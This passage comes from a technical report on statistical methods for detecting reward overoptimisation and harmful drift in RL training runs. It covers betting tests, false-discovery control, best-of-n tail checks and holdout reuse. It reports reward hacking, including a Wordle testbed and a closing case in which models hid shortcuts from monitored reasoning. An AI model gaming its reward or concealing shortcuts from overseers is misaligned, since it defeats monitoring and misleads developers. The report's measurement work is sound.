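compared with Var(y)/n for the gold labels alone. When N is very large, the first term disappears, and the correction helps if Var(y − c) is less than Var(y). Since Var(y − c) = Var(y) + Var(c) − 2Cov(y, c), this requires the covariance to exceed half of Var(c). If y and c have the same variance, their correlation ρ must exceed 0.5.

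Multiplying the judge's scores by a constant m in both parts of the formula keeps the estimate unbiased, provided the developer chooses m without using the new labels. Setting m to Cov(y, c)/Var(c) gives the lowest variance, (1 − ρ²)Var(y)/n. The next table shows how many gold labels this saves for win-or-lose comparisons with a win rate near one half, assuming unlimited verdicts and a judge that errs equally often in both directions.

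| Judge agrees with the gold label | Labels needed, simple correction | Labels needed, best m |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120% | 84% |
| 77% | 92% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% |

A judge that agreed with human comparisons 77% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did, would save at most 29% of the labels, because much of the variation in a single human comparison comes from disagreement between people that no judge can predict. The savings are likely to be larger when the gold label comes from carefully checking a fact or a program.

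In the hypothetical run, a judge with 80% agreement would raise the power to detect the fall between checkpoints 10 and 20 from 65% to about 81%. This requires fresh gold labels at both checkpoints, because reusing the average of y − c from an earlier checkpoint would assume that the judge's bias had not changed. A betting test can also use the corrected result for each labelled prompt, but the maximum bet is smaller because a corrected result can lie below 0 or above 1.

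*CELEUS* uses a version of this correction. It samples questions more often when a small model's score seems likely to be wrong, then divides each correction by the probability of picking that question, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The small models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special training for the task, while most of the models under evaluation had about 70 billion.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, a standard betting method needed a median of 8,144 evaluated questions to narrow the interval to a width of 0.05. The full CELEUS method needed 3,242. A version that selected questions at random and used no cheap scores needed 5,110, so much of the saving came from other parts of the method. At that precision, evaluating 20 checkpoints separately with the full method would take about 65,000 labels.

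### Detecting harm with no new labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for deployed models so that it needs no labels after deployment. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. Using labelled data from before deployment, they choose a threshold on the estimated error that separates most large errors from small ones. They then track the share of new inputs above the threshold, subtract the share of false flags in the original data, and allow for uncertainty in both. The test raises an alarm when the result exceeds the original rate of large errors by more than a tolerance.

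Without labels, the test relies on the assumption that, at every point in deployment, the average share of inputs the second model wrongly flags is no higher than in the original data. In the experiments, this assumption held about half the time, and when it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point.

On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the new method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the estimated errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data with natural differences between states and years, the new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The new method's figures come from its more sensitive version, which tests for a rise only in the large errors that the second model flags. The version that tests for a rise in all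 large errors had much less power and detected nothing on one of the four datasets.

These results are impressive because the second model predicted the size of errors poorly. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, and reward exploitation is most likely to cause missed alarms. Suppose bad answers rise from 10% to 20% of the total, and the second model scores every new bad answer as good. The share of flagged answers does not change, so the method cannot detect the increase. Training against a reward model favours bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and judges have missed damage of this kind in controlled training runs. A label-free alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the policy is healthy.

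### Checking the highest-scoring answers

A reward model can rank answers well on average and still be wrong about the ones it scores highest. This matters most for best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the top-scoring answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the risk with a curve Q(u), the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy score. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

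V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At n = 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can fall as n grows only if Q slopes downwards somewhere. The outcome at very high scores depends on the errors. If true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it, V(n) keeps rising towards the maximum when the errors are normally distributed, levels off when they have an exponential tail, and eventually returns to the average of an unselected answer when their tail is heavier. In the last case, an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error. If errors vary most among bad answers, even normally distributed errors can push V(n) below that average. In one simulation where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 82.8% of the time.

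Their check compares the average true reward of the top-scoring answers with the average of all answers. A negative difference is a sign that the top scores are misleading. They applied it to 13 reward models on five tasks, with n = 32 answers per prompt. Six of the 65 combinations had a negative difference, all on the same programming task. For these six, using half of the data to choose a limit on n improved accuracy on the other half by about nine percentage points over always using n = 32.

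The tail check was almost perfect at predicting where a limit would help, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. The tail check's main advantage is that it shows which values of n are at risk.

The check needs gold labels, but it suggests which answers to label. During training, a developer could label extra answers from the top of the proxy's range, where exploitation should appear first, but would have to measure Q again at each checkpoint. A pool of 32 answers also gives little information about the top 0.1% of scores, and Gui and colleagues show that no finite pool can rule out a decline at larger n.

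### Rare disasters

Some failures are too rare to affect an average win rate but serious enough to matter. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because −log 0.05 is about 3. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the planned sample must have about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

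In the hypothetical run, 200 clean answers from one checkpoint would show only that its failure rate is below about 1.5%. Betting tests don't reduce the number of clean trials needed. Even with the largest allowed bet, wealth still takes about 30,000 clean trials to reach 20, and the first failure reduces it to zero. A judge could check the answers more cheaply, but if it catches only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many clean trials. Measuring the share it catches requires examples of the failures, which the developer may not have for a type of failure that training has just created.

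A small KL divergence from the starting model does not rule out such failures. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while keeping the KL arbitrarily close to zero. A heavy tail means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose that under the starting model, the chance that proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t² for every t above 1. The average proxy reward is then 2, and one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. A new policy gives such answers once in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward doubles to 4, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0008. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, almost none of the gain reflects better answers. An evaluation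 with 200 prompts has only a 2% chance of including an answer that scores above 10,000.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without bound. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised average reward by only 0.026, at a KL of about 13. However, they note that errors are probably not independent of true reward in practice, and future reward models may have heavier tails. A bounded reward, such as a judge's win-or-lose verdict, prevents the unlimited gains in their theorem, but it can still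 reward rare failures.

A limit on each answer's probability gives more protection than a limit on average KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a related post, suggests capping the odds ratio for any action relative to the starting model. If no complete answer can become more than ten times as likely as before, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can rise to at most 1 in 10,000. A KL of 10 would allow the same rate to rise to about 90%. With the cap, the developer could certify the starting model once, using about 300,000 trials without a failure, and apply the result to every checkpoint. The cap would also severely limit learning, because a good answer that the starting model gives once in 1,000 attempts could never appear more than once in 100.

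## What happens to error rates across many runs, seeds and metrics?

A 5% limit on false stops covers one test of one run, but laboratories rarely train only one. They repeat a run with several random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and try different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the KL penalty. They also score each run on several measures and keep starting new runs. If 50 independent runs are all healthy and each has a 5% chance of a false stop, the chance of at least one false stop is 92%. If each of those 50 runs has a separate 5% alarm for each of four quality measures, the laboratory should expect about ten false alarms.

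### Any error, or a share of errors

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when there are no rejections. If a laboratory usually stops 20 of its 50 runs, a false discovery rate of 5% allows roughly one false stop per sweep. When every run is healthy, any stop is false, so the two rates are equal.

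For alarms during a sweep, the false discovery rate seems the better choice, because a false stop interrupts one run and the developer can resume it from a saved checkpoint. For release, the familywise rate is safer. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) points out that controlling the familywise rate lets the developer choose freely among the certified candidates. A low false discovery rate doesn't allow this. Suppose 20 candidates are certified and one is bad. A developer who releases the one with the highest proxy reward may well choose the bad one, because exploiting the reward raises a candidate's score.

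### One threshold for every run

The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate by dividing the permitted error equally among the tests, whether these are separate runs or checkpoints of one run. With K runs and a total error rate of α, a developer acts on a run when its wealth reaches K/α. The guarantee holds however the runs depend on one another.

To keep the total error rate at 5% across 50 runs, the threshold must rise from 20 for a single run to 1,000. Its logarithm rises from 3.0 to 6.9, so the test needs about 2.3 times as many comparisons. For example, a sceptic who bets with λ = 0.4 against a null of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.6 needs about 340 comparisons instead of 150. With 5,000 runs, the test would need only 3.8 times as many comparisons as with a single run.

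For several measures of the same run, the developer can average the sceptics' wealth, and the average is also an e-process. With four measures, the average reaches 20 whenever the wealth for one measure reaches 80, which is the Bonferroni threshold, and sooner if several measures decline together. But reaching 20 shows only that at least one measure has declined. As with separate groups of users, a release rule that requires every measure to pass its own continuation test needs no correction.

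### The e-BH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the standard Benjamini-Hochberg method to e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null, such as the wealth of an e-process when the developer stops it. The adapted procedure, e-BH, ranks the K runs from most wealth to least, finds the largest k for which the kth run's wealth is at least K/(kα), and rejects the null for the top k runs.

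The table applies the procedure to alarm tests on ten hypothetical runs with α = 5%.

| Rank | Wealth | Threshold, 200/k | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 200 | yes |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | no |
| 3 | 70 | 67 | yes |
| 4 | 52 | 50 | yes |
| 5 | 31 | 40 | no |
| 6 | 8 | 33 | no |
| 7–10 | below 2 | 29 to 20 | no |

The largest k that meets the condition is 4, so the developer stops the top four runs, including the one that missed its own threshold. Bonferroni would stop only the first run because it uses a threshold of 200 for every run.

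*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a version of this proof. If the procedure stops R runs, each of them has wealth of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times its wealth. Each false stop adds 1/R to the share of false stops, so that share is at most α/K times the total wealth of the healthy runs. The expected value of that total is at most K₀, the number of healthy runs, so the false discovery rate is at most αK₀/K.

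The last step adds expected values, so it is valid even if the runs share a reward model, prompts or raters. Benjamini and Hochberg's original method needs p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way. The usual correction for other kinds of dependence divides the target error rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 4.5 for 50 runs. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often give more power when their assumptions hold.

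*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the proof requires only that the expected wealth of the healthy runs total at most K. A developer could therefore use prior knowledge to set the starting stakes, giving larger ones to runs without a KL penalty and smaller ones to the rest, provided that the stakes sum to K.

If ten of the 50 runs are declining, the procedure can stop all ten at a wealth of 100, which takes about 230 comparisons each instead of the 340 that Bonferroni requires. But adding ten runs that any test would stop, such as runs with an absurd learning rate, would let the procedure stop an eleventh run at a wealth of only 109. The laboratory should therefore decide which runs belong to a sweep before it sees their results, and leave out runs it expects to fail.

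### When one run reveals another's future

A crossing counts under Bonferroni even if the wealth later falls. With e-BH, the developer must use the wealth when the test stops, because the highest wealth so far can have an expected value above 1. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) gives the same limit of αK₀/K when the runs' tests stop at different times, provided that every e-process is valid given the information from all the runs.

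Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, explain that this condition matters because an e-process that is valid given only its own run's data may not be valid for a developer who can also see the other runs. Suppose two healthy runs always receive the same verdict on the same prompt, and raters judge run A one prompt ahead of run B. A developer can then keep betting on B while A's results predict a win, and stop just before the first loss. With λ = 0.4 and even odds, this strategy gives an expected final wealth of 1.25.

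Wang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if each round's results are independent of earlier rounds, given what is known just before the round, such as the prompt. A laboratory can arrange this by drawing a fresh prompt and having raters judge every run on it before moving to the next. Results within a round can still depend on one another in any way.

### Runs that arrive one after another

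The e-BH procedure compares all the runs together, but a training programme may last for months, and a developer can't wait for the last run before stopping the first. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, treats the permitted error as a budget. In a standard version, the budget starts at 0.05. A test with error rate a reduces it by a/(1 − a) if it fails to reject and adds 0.05 if it rejects. The expected number of false rejections is then at most 0.05 × (R + 1), where R is the expected number of all rejections.

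This guarantee assumes that each test keeps its stated error rate regardless of the results of earlier tests. Feng and colleagues, whose BAC and BABR policies use alpha-investing, satisfy the assumption by testing software updates only on newly collected data. A laboratory that reused prompts across tests might violate it. A long series of healthy runs also uses up the budget, which makes the next real decline harder to detect.

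There is a version for e-values, called e-LOND. The developer gives run t a share γₜ, with all the shares summing to at most 1, and stops the run when its wealth reaches

1 / (α γₜ (S + 1)),

where S is the number of runs stopped so far. A false stop is one of at least S + 1 stops, so it adds at most αγₜ times the run's wealth to the share of false stops. The expected total is therefore at most α. Runs can overlap and share a reward model, as long as each e-process is valid given the information from all of them.

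With equal shares for up to 50 runs, the threshold starts at 1,000 and falls to 200 after four stops. If the number of runs is unknown, the developer can give run t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), since these shares sum to 1 over an endless series. With no earlier stops, the 20th run then has a threshold of 8,400, which takes about 450 comparisons to reach in the running example. A laboratory that can plan the number of runs in advance should use equal shares.

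### Watching many runs for a change

False change-point alarms multiply in the same way. Suppose 50 independent healthy runs each have a detector with an average run length of 400 checkpoints. One run of 20 checkpoints has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, but the group produces one about every eight checkpoints. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, explains that setting the average run length for each stream approximately controls the number of false alarms in a given period, but not the share of alarms that are false.

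*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a finite average run length is incompatible with the usual limits on error. If no stream ever changes, a false alarm will eventually occur, and a developer who waits for it will act on a report in which every detection is false. This is true even if the first alarm takes 10,000 observations on average. The paper therefore divides the false discovery rate by the expected monitoring time, a ratio it calls "error over patience". If that ratio is at most α, monitoring that lasts B steps on average has a false discovery rate of at most αB.

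The method runs an e-detector on each stream and applies e-BH to the results. For 50 runs of 20 checkpoints and a false discovery rate of 5%, α is 0.0025. A run monitored alone needs evidence of 400 to raise an alarm. Among 50 runs, one run needs 20,000 to raise an alarm by itself, while five raising alarms together need 4,000 each. For the sudden drop of 0.10 in win rate, the theoretical delay rises from 1.5 checkpoints for a run monitored alone to about 2.4 if only one of the 50 runs drops, or 2.0 if five drop together.

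In simulations with fixed change points, the method detected more real changes than a version of CUSUM with a time-adjusted threshold, and detected them sooner. Detectors that tested only whether any stream had changed could raise an alarm sooner still. Such a detector may be the better choice when every run trains against the same reward model, because one flaw in that model could damage all the runs.

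### Choosing among training configurations

At the end of a sweep, a developer usually wants one good configuration. Learn-then-Test, the main method in Farzaneh and Simeone's monograph, starts with a list of candidates from any kind of search. The null hypothesis for each candidate is that its failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. The developer tests all the candidates on fresh data, controlling the familywise error rate, and can then choose any that pass. The reasoning is the same as for certifying frozen checkpoints.

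Farzaneh and Simeone tested Learn-then-Test on 12 classifiers of clothing images. They set a limit of 20% on the error rate and allowed a 20% chance that the chosen classifier would exceed it. Over 100 random splits of the data, choosing the classifier with the fewest errors exceeded the limit 53% of the time, compared with 3% for Learn-then-Test. The gap is probably this large only when samples are small or noisy. In the one split for which they list every result, which has 10,000 test examples, both methods would choose the same classifier.

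If the developer ranks the candidates before seeing the test data, fixed sequence testing avoids dividing the error rate among them. It tests the candidates in order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. A false certificate requires the first bad candidate tested to pass, which has at most a 5% chance. Ranking by proxy reward would work poorly, because the run that exploited its reward most might come first, and its failure would end the procedure with no certificates.

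An adaptive version uses e-processes to save labels. In each round, it usually evaluates the uncertified candidate with the most wealth, but sometimes picks one at random. The choice of candidate affects only the method's speed, because a candidate's wealth stays the same in rounds when it isn't evaluated. Farzaneh and Simeone tested 20 settings of a wireless network scheduler, using e-BH and a budget of 2,000 simulated episodes. The adaptive rule took about 150 episodes to find half as many reliable settings as random selection found with the whole budget. With Bonferroni instead of e-BH, it took about 335.

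These methods are for settings that can change after training, such as a language model's sampling temperature, so every candidate can use the same trained model. In reinforcement learning, each configuration needs its own training run. The certificate then covers only the frozen checkpoint from that run, and the same configuration with a different seed may produce a worse policy.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

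Collecting more labels for one run doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds. To compare two training methods, a developer has to train with each one several times, and these repeated runs are the most expensive kind of evidence. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) found 18 papers at a major 2022 conference that tested methods on a standard set of simulated robots. Eleven of them used only three to five runs, and three used more than ten.

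AdaStop is a group sequential test in which each observation is the final score of one training run. The developer trains each agent with a few seeds, tests for a difference, and adds more seeds if the result is unclear, up to a fixed maximum. The test shuffles the scores between agents thousands of times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. It limits the familywise error rate across all looks and all pairs of agents.

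A shuffling test doesn't require normally distributed scores, but it does require enough seeds. With three seeds per agent, the six scores can be divided into two groups of three in only ten distinct ways, so an ordinary shuffling test can't give a p-value below 10%. Reaching significance at the 5% level takes at least four seeds per agent.

Mathieu and colleagues used AdaStop to compare two algorithms on a simulated running robot. With up to 20 seeds per algorithm, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 seeds on average, while tests with a fixed sample size needed 15 seeds for 80% power. When they compared four algorithms on that robot, five seeds were enough for every decision about the best one. The comparisons that used all 30 permitted seeds were those in which the test found no difference.

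AdaStop's guarantee is exact only for the hypothesis that two agents have identical score distributions. For the hypothesis that their averages are equal, it is approximate and improves with more seeds. In one simulation, two agents had equal averages, but one scored far above its usual level in a tenth of its runs. AdaStop reported a difference up to 20% of the time instead of 5%. A method that collapses with one seed in ten would cause the same problem, and such collapses seem plausible when training against a learned reward. AdaStop also compares agents on only one task at a time and doesn't control the risk of naming the wrong agent as better.

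### The best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each observed win rate comes from 200 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 0.035. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest observed win rate is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.065, above the true value. The next table shows how this bias grows with the number of checkpoints.

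| Equally good checkpoints | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.113 |

A sweep of 50 runs with 20 checkpoints each has 1,000 candidates. If all were equally good, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's quality by more than the hypothetical run's true loss between its peak and its end. This bias is smaller when some checkpoints are clearly worse, because fewer of them are likely to score highest. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint also reduces it, because the checkpoints' errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias for 20 checkpoints falls to about 0.046.

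Reporting only a fresh evaluation corrects this bias, as it does after an early stop. In the hypothetical run, the fresh evaluation adds 200 comparisons to the original 4,000. If the 20 checkpoints are equally good, the new score will be lower than the old one about 95% of the time, so a drop on its own doesn't mean that the checkpoint is bad. A developer who keeps trying other checkpoints until one does well on its second evaluation brings the bias back.

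*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 blog post, describes a certification that failed in this way. Its purpose was to find examples of reward hacking, so it certified policies that exploited their reward rather than good ones. A small language model played a word-guessing game for a proxy reward that gave more credit for letters in the wrong position than in the right one. The true score rewarded solving the game quickly. To be certified, a policy had to have a higher proxy score and a lower true score than the model it started from.

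After about ten other attempts, a policy passed the gate with a fall of 0.051 in its true score. The author then found that the evaluation had given different secret words to different policies. The policy's weights had not been saved, so the author trained two new models with the same recipe and tested them on the same words as the starting model. Their true scores changed by −0.002 and +0.002. The author withdrew the certification and blamed the winner's curse, the tendency of selected results to be inflated by luck. That is plausible, but the original model could not be retested, so differences between training runs could also have contributed.

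The author changed the recipe to produce a larger effect rather than repeating it until it passed. The final policy raised the proxy score by 0.137 and lowered the true score by 0.038. It solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53% for the starting model. The paired evaluation makes this result more credible than the original one, but it comes from a single seed, and the fall in true score is smaller than the earlier one that disappeared.

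## What if the threshold was chosen after seeing the data?

Most guarantees depend on choices developers make before any labels arrive, but teams often revise them later. When a run falls just short of the threshold, someone may suggest that a 10% error rate would have been reasonable, or that a loss of 0.03 is tolerable. Sequential theory allows some late choices but not others.

| Choice made late | Does the guarantee survive? | Condition |
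|---|---|---|
| When to stop | yes | the developer set each bet before seeing its result |
| Significance level | yes, in a weaker form | the evidence is an e-value |
| Tolerated loss | yes | a confidence sequence covers the quantity |
| Metric or subgroup | only with a correction | the correction counts every metric the developer could have picked |

Ville's inequality holds for any stopping rule, as Polson and colleagues emphasise, so a developer can abandon the planned rule halfway through a run. But the developer can't change the bets after seeing their results, for example by replacing λ = 0.2 with λ = 0.4 because 0.4 would have earned more.

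### Significance levels chosen afterwards

An ordinary p-value fails when the data determine the significance level, as Koning (2023) shows in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*. Suppose a developer claims a rejection at the 1% level if p is at most 0.01, and otherwise tests at the 5% level. In 10,000 healthy runs, this leads to about 500 false stops, 100 at the 1% level and 400 at the 5% level. A developer who had committed to the 1% level in advance would have made only those 100.

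Koning measures the excess by dividing each false stop by the level claimed for it, so that a false stop counts as 100 at the 1% level and as 20 at the 5% level. The average over all 10,000 runs is

(100 × 100 + 400 × 20) / 10,000 = 1.8.

For any level fixed in advance, this average is at most 1. When the developer chooses the level after seeing the data, the average can exceed 1, and it increases as the choice of levels gets finer. If the developer reports p itself as the level whenever p is below 5%, but never reports a level below 0.1%, the average is 4.9. Without that lower limit, it is infinite.

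The excess matters when stronger evidence leads to more drastic action. Grünwald's *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) gives an example with four possible actions during an epidemic, from doing nothing to vaccinating everyone. In training, the actions might be to continue, pause the run, discard it, or abandon the whole recipe. Suppose a false alarm does 20, 100 or 500 units of harm when it leads to the second, third or fourth action, and the developer wants the expected harm from false alarms to be at most 1. The natural rule is to take the most drastic action whose harm, multiplied by p, is at most 1, but this rule's expected harm is 2.6.

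E-values solve this problem. Let E be the sceptic's wealth when the test stops, and let the developer choose α from the data in any way at all. Let I be 1 if the developer rejects the null, which requires E ≥ 1/α, and 0 otherwise. If the null is true, then

expected value of I/α ≤ 1.

Whether or not the developer rejects, I/α is at most E. The expected value of E is at most 1, so the expected value of I/α is also at most 1.

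Koning also proves the converse, that the guarantee holds only if 1/p is an e-value. This is because the worst choice of α is the smallest level at which the test still rejects, which is the p-value. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) classifies the best tests for several kinds of late choice and finds that these must also use e-values.

With an e-value, the developer in the four-action example can take the most drastic action whose cost does not exceed the sceptic's wealth. With a wealth of 120, the developer can discard the run but not abandon the recipe. The costs can change after the labels arrive, for instance if compute becomes scarce. This partly answers the Bayesian complaint that a fixed error rate ignores costs, and it doesn't need a prior.

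The guarantee limits the average of I/α, not the error rate among rejections claimed at a particular level. For example, a developer might choose α = 1% only when wealth has reached 100. Every time the developer makes that choice in a healthy run, the rejection is false, although this happens in at most 1% of healthy runs. Koning shows that no useful test can guarantee the correct error rate separately for every chosen level. The chance of any false stop also depends on the loosest level the developer would have accepted. A developer who would have accepted 10% has up to a 10% chance of a false stop, even if the report claims 1%.

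As with e-BH, the developer must use the wealth at the time of stopping. If wealth peaked at 50 and then fell to 3, the developer can still use the peak to reject at a 5% level fixed in advance, but a level chosen afterwards can't be below 1/3.

This flexibility reduces power. In Koning's example, a single normal observation has a mean of 0 under the null and 1 under the alternative, with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary 5% test rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 3.14, but a test that allows any level to be chosen afterwards rejects only when it reaches 20, which lowers the power from 26% to 0.6%. A developer who already uses a betting test loses no further power, since its threshold is already 20. Grünwald points out that any ordinary 5% test can be turned into an e-value that equals 20 if p ≤ 0.05 and 0 otherwise. This keeps all of the test's power but can never support rejection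 at a level below 5%.

### Tolerated losses and metrics

A developer who doesn't know in advance how large a loss to tolerate can use a confidence sequence and choose the tolerance after seeing the data. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true win rate, and any conclusion that follows from them is then correct. Suppose a frozen checkpoint wins 100 of 200 direct comparisons with its reference. If each sceptic spreads the starting money evenly over all possible win rates, the interval runs from about 0.385 to 0.615. The developer can conclude that the checkpoint's win rate is at most 0.115 below an even match, which is within a tolerance of 0.12 or 0.15, even if those figures were chosen afterwards. Considering more tolerances doesn't increase the chance of error, because a conclusion can be false only if an interval misses the true win rate.

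Fixing the tolerance in advance makes better use of the labels. If the developer had chosen 0.10 beforehand and bet on an even match, the same 200 results would have raised the sceptic's wealth to 59, enough to certify that the loss was below 0.10. A confidence sequence doesn't determine which losses are acceptable, so a team that raises its tolerance until a checkpoint passes may make a bad release decision even if its statistical claim is correct.

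Choosing a metric for its result is different, because each metric has its own confidence sequence with its own 5% chance of error. A developer looking for the most striking result is likely to pick a metric whose sequence has missed the true value.

The correction widens the interval only modestly if the developer lists the metrics in advance. In the example, giving each of 20 metrics an error rate of 0.25% widens the interval from ±0.115 to ±0.142. But the list must include every metric or subgroup that the developer might have reported. If someone invents a metric after reading the answers, no such list exists, and the safest remedy is to test the metric on fresh labels.

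### Reusing a holdout set

A holdout set is data that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for evaluation. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists "checking a stopping condition" as a common way of reusing one. Reuse becomes dangerous when earlier results influence what the developer tests next.

Suppose a holdout set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers and sees each score. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, then combine all 100 by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 60% on the holdout set, but only about 50% on new questions.

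Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each query reveals. For each quantity, it compares the average on data the team can examine freely with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it only confirms that they agree. Otherwise, it returns an estimate with random noise added. With n independent holdout examples, it can answer a number of adaptive queries exponential in n, as long as no more than about n² of them reveal overfitting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, both sets would need gold labels, because proxy reward on held-out prompts doesn't reveal overoptimisation.

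The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015) is a simpler method designed for machine-learning competitions. It records the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.05 the Ladder can release only about 20 new values, however many submissions arrive.

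The Ladder sets no fixed limit on the number of submissions. After k submissions scored on n test examples, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), up to a further logarithmic factor in n. On an ordinary leaderboard that reveals every score, the error can grow in proportion to √k. Even with the Ladder's bound, guaranteeing an error below 0.10 with 95% probability and a margin of 0.05 takes about 33,000 test examples for 20 submissions and about 50,000 for 1,000. Actual overfitting may be much milder. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a real competition, they found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard, and the differences between its scores and the Ladder's were not statistically significant.

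*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when several teams share a holdout set, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder is also better suited to choosing a checkpoint than to deciding when to stop, because it doesn't report declines. In the hypothetical run, it would keep repeating its best score while the true win rate fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

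A stopping rule can reveal even less than the Ladder if the team learns only whether to continue or stop, and training ends at the first "stop". The team then reaches each checkpoint only after hearing "continue" every time before it, so the holdout set has no influence on which policies they test. Dividing 5% among 20 ordinary tests therefore keeps the overall error rate to at most 5%, even if all the tests use the same prompts.

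When the team changes its recipe because of where the last run stopped, the holdout set begins to influence the policies. Each run can end in 21 ways, counting the possibility that it never stops, so five successive runs could involve about 4.1 million different tests. Dividing the error rate among all of them restores the guarantee, by a counting argument that Dwork and colleagues use and that also underlies the REUSE gate. This takes only about three times as many prompts as a single run. But the count is valid only if the team learns nothing else from the holdout set.

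### Rules tuned on past runs

Teams may also tune a stopping rule on past runs, for example by choosing how long proxy reward can stay flat before training ends. Tuning on past runs doesn't affect a betting test's guarantee, which comes from Ville's inequality. A team can use old runs to choose λ or the schedule of looks, then apply the test to fresh labels from a new run.

A rule based on proxy reward has no such guarantee, so the developer has to estimate its error rate from past runs. Suppose a developer tries 100 rules on 20 healthy runs, and each rule has a true false-stop rate of 10%. Each rule has a 12% chance of making no false stops, so about 12 of the 100 would look perfect. Farzaneh and Simeone similarly point out that choosing hyperparameters by their best result favours settings that were merely lucky.

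The developer therefore needs to test the chosen rule on runs that weren't used to choose it. The sample size is the number of runs, because checkpoints from the same run are correlated. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-stop rate is below 5% requires 59 healthy runs without a false stop, and few teams have that many.

Past runs count as independent data only if the same process that produced them will produce the new run. Several seeds of one recipe come close to meeting this condition, but if they all trained against one reward model, they provide little evidence of how the rule would perform with another. Runs that branch from the same checkpoint share its training history, and a run whose recipe the team changed in response to earlier results depends on those results.

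Developers also can't use runs that an older rule cut short to tell whether a more patient rule would have done better, because nobody knows whether those runs would have improved. Even the measured error rate depends on the threshold the developer uses to define onset.

### When the test becomes a target

If a team keeps changing its recipe until a run passes the test, that run may have passed by luck. The team can correct for this by testing each version on fresh labels and dividing the allowed error rate among the attempts.

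That correction doesn't help with errors that the raters share. Suppose 20 recipes produce equally good policies, but raters misjudge each policy's win rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. Even with unlimited labels, the highest-rated policy's measured win rate would be 0.056 too high on average. Fresh labels from the same raters would give the same inflated win rate.

Putting the test's score into the reward is worse, because training then searches for the test's weaknesses at every step. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to earn reward) became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

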